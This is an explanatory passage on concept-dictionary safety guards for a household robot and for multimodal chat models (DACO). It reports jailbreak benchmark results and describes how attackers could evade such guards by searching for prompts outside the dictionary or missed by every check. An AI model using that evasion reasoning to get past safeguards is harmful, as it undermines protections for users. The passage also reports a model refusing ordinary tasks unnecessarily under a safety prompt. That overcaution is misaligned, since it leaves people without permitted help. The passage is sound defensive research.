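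A short list of concepts can also miss hazards in a kitchen. Suppose "gasoline" has a harmfulness of 0.9 and "stove" 0.3, and each has a weight of 0.8 when present. Gasoline alone scores 0.72, below the default threshold of 0.85, so the robot can refuel a lawnmower. Gasoline on a stove scores 0.96 and triggers the guard. But if "metal mug" has a harmfulness of 0.1 and "microwave" 0.2, they score only 0.24 together, although putting the mug in the microwave is dangerous. Raising their ratings enough to catch this would trigger the guard whenever both objects are in view. The benchmark includes this hazard, and the low overall success rate suggests that the actual guard handles most such combinations better than the simplified one in this example.

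The dictionary has to suit the robot's surroundings. A dictionary built from the hazard tasks themselves cut the attack success rate on those tasks from 73.4% to 10.9%, while one built from a different benchmark cut it only to 27.6%. Performance leveled off at about 128 concepts, so a longer list of the same kind would probably not close the gap. Wen and colleagues acknowledge that the guard may miss hazards nobody anticipated, and that it does not address dangers from faulty vision or unstable movement. Their main tests also don't include an attacker who knows the dictionary and looks for dangerous instructions outside it.

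In household tasks where risks arose during the task, the guard reduced the completion rate of the model Qwen2.5-VL from 66.5% to 59.2%. A safety prompt reduced it to 29.8%, mostly because the model refused unnecessarily. The guard's small loss is easier to accept because a robot's false alarm usually leaves a chore unfinished, while a missed hazard can injure someone.

### Larger dictionaries for chat models

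Chat models that accept images need a much longer list of concepts. In *DACO*, Luo, Yang and colleagues built a dictionary of about 15,000 concepts from a general English word list and 400,000 captioned images. To get a direction for each concept, they subtracted the model's average activations on unrelated examples from its average activations on related ones. They then started training an SAE from these directions, so that its features would be easier to label as desirable or undesirable. While the model writes, DACO cancels the undesirable features and strengthens the desirable ones.

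Luo and colleagues tested the method with JailBreakV, a collection of jailbreaks that combine text and images. A separate safety model scored the answers from 0 to 1, where higher is safer. MMMU is a test of college-level questions with pictures.

| Model | Safety before | Safety after | MMMU before | MMMU after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 0.543 | 0.841 | 54.6% | 52.1% |
| LLaVA-1.6-7B | 0.203 | 0.803 | 34.6% | 33.1% |
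| InternVL3.5-8B | 0.649 | 0.970 | 66.3% | 62.0% |

The gains in safety are large, while MMMU scores fall by 1.5 to 4.3 points. Part of the benefit comes from the SAE. Using the 15,000 concepts directly, with sparse coding, gave Qwen a safety score of 0.752 and an MMMU score of 49.6%. The SAE version was also faster, adding about 15% to the time per token, compared with 49% for sparse coding.

DACO changes selected concepts and keeps the rest of the activations, as the robot guard does. Discarding the residual would probably filter out little, because 15,000 concepts can rebuild almost any activations, as with SpLiCE. With a dictionary this large, the protection depends on correctly labeling which concepts are undesirable, and a concept such as "weapon" can also appear in a harmless history lesson.

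An imperfect detector or steering method can still add protection behind other safeguards. If two checks each miss 20% of jailbreaks and their misses are independent, only 4% get past both. But an attacker who can test prompts against the whole system will search for those that both miss, so the real share is likely to be higher.
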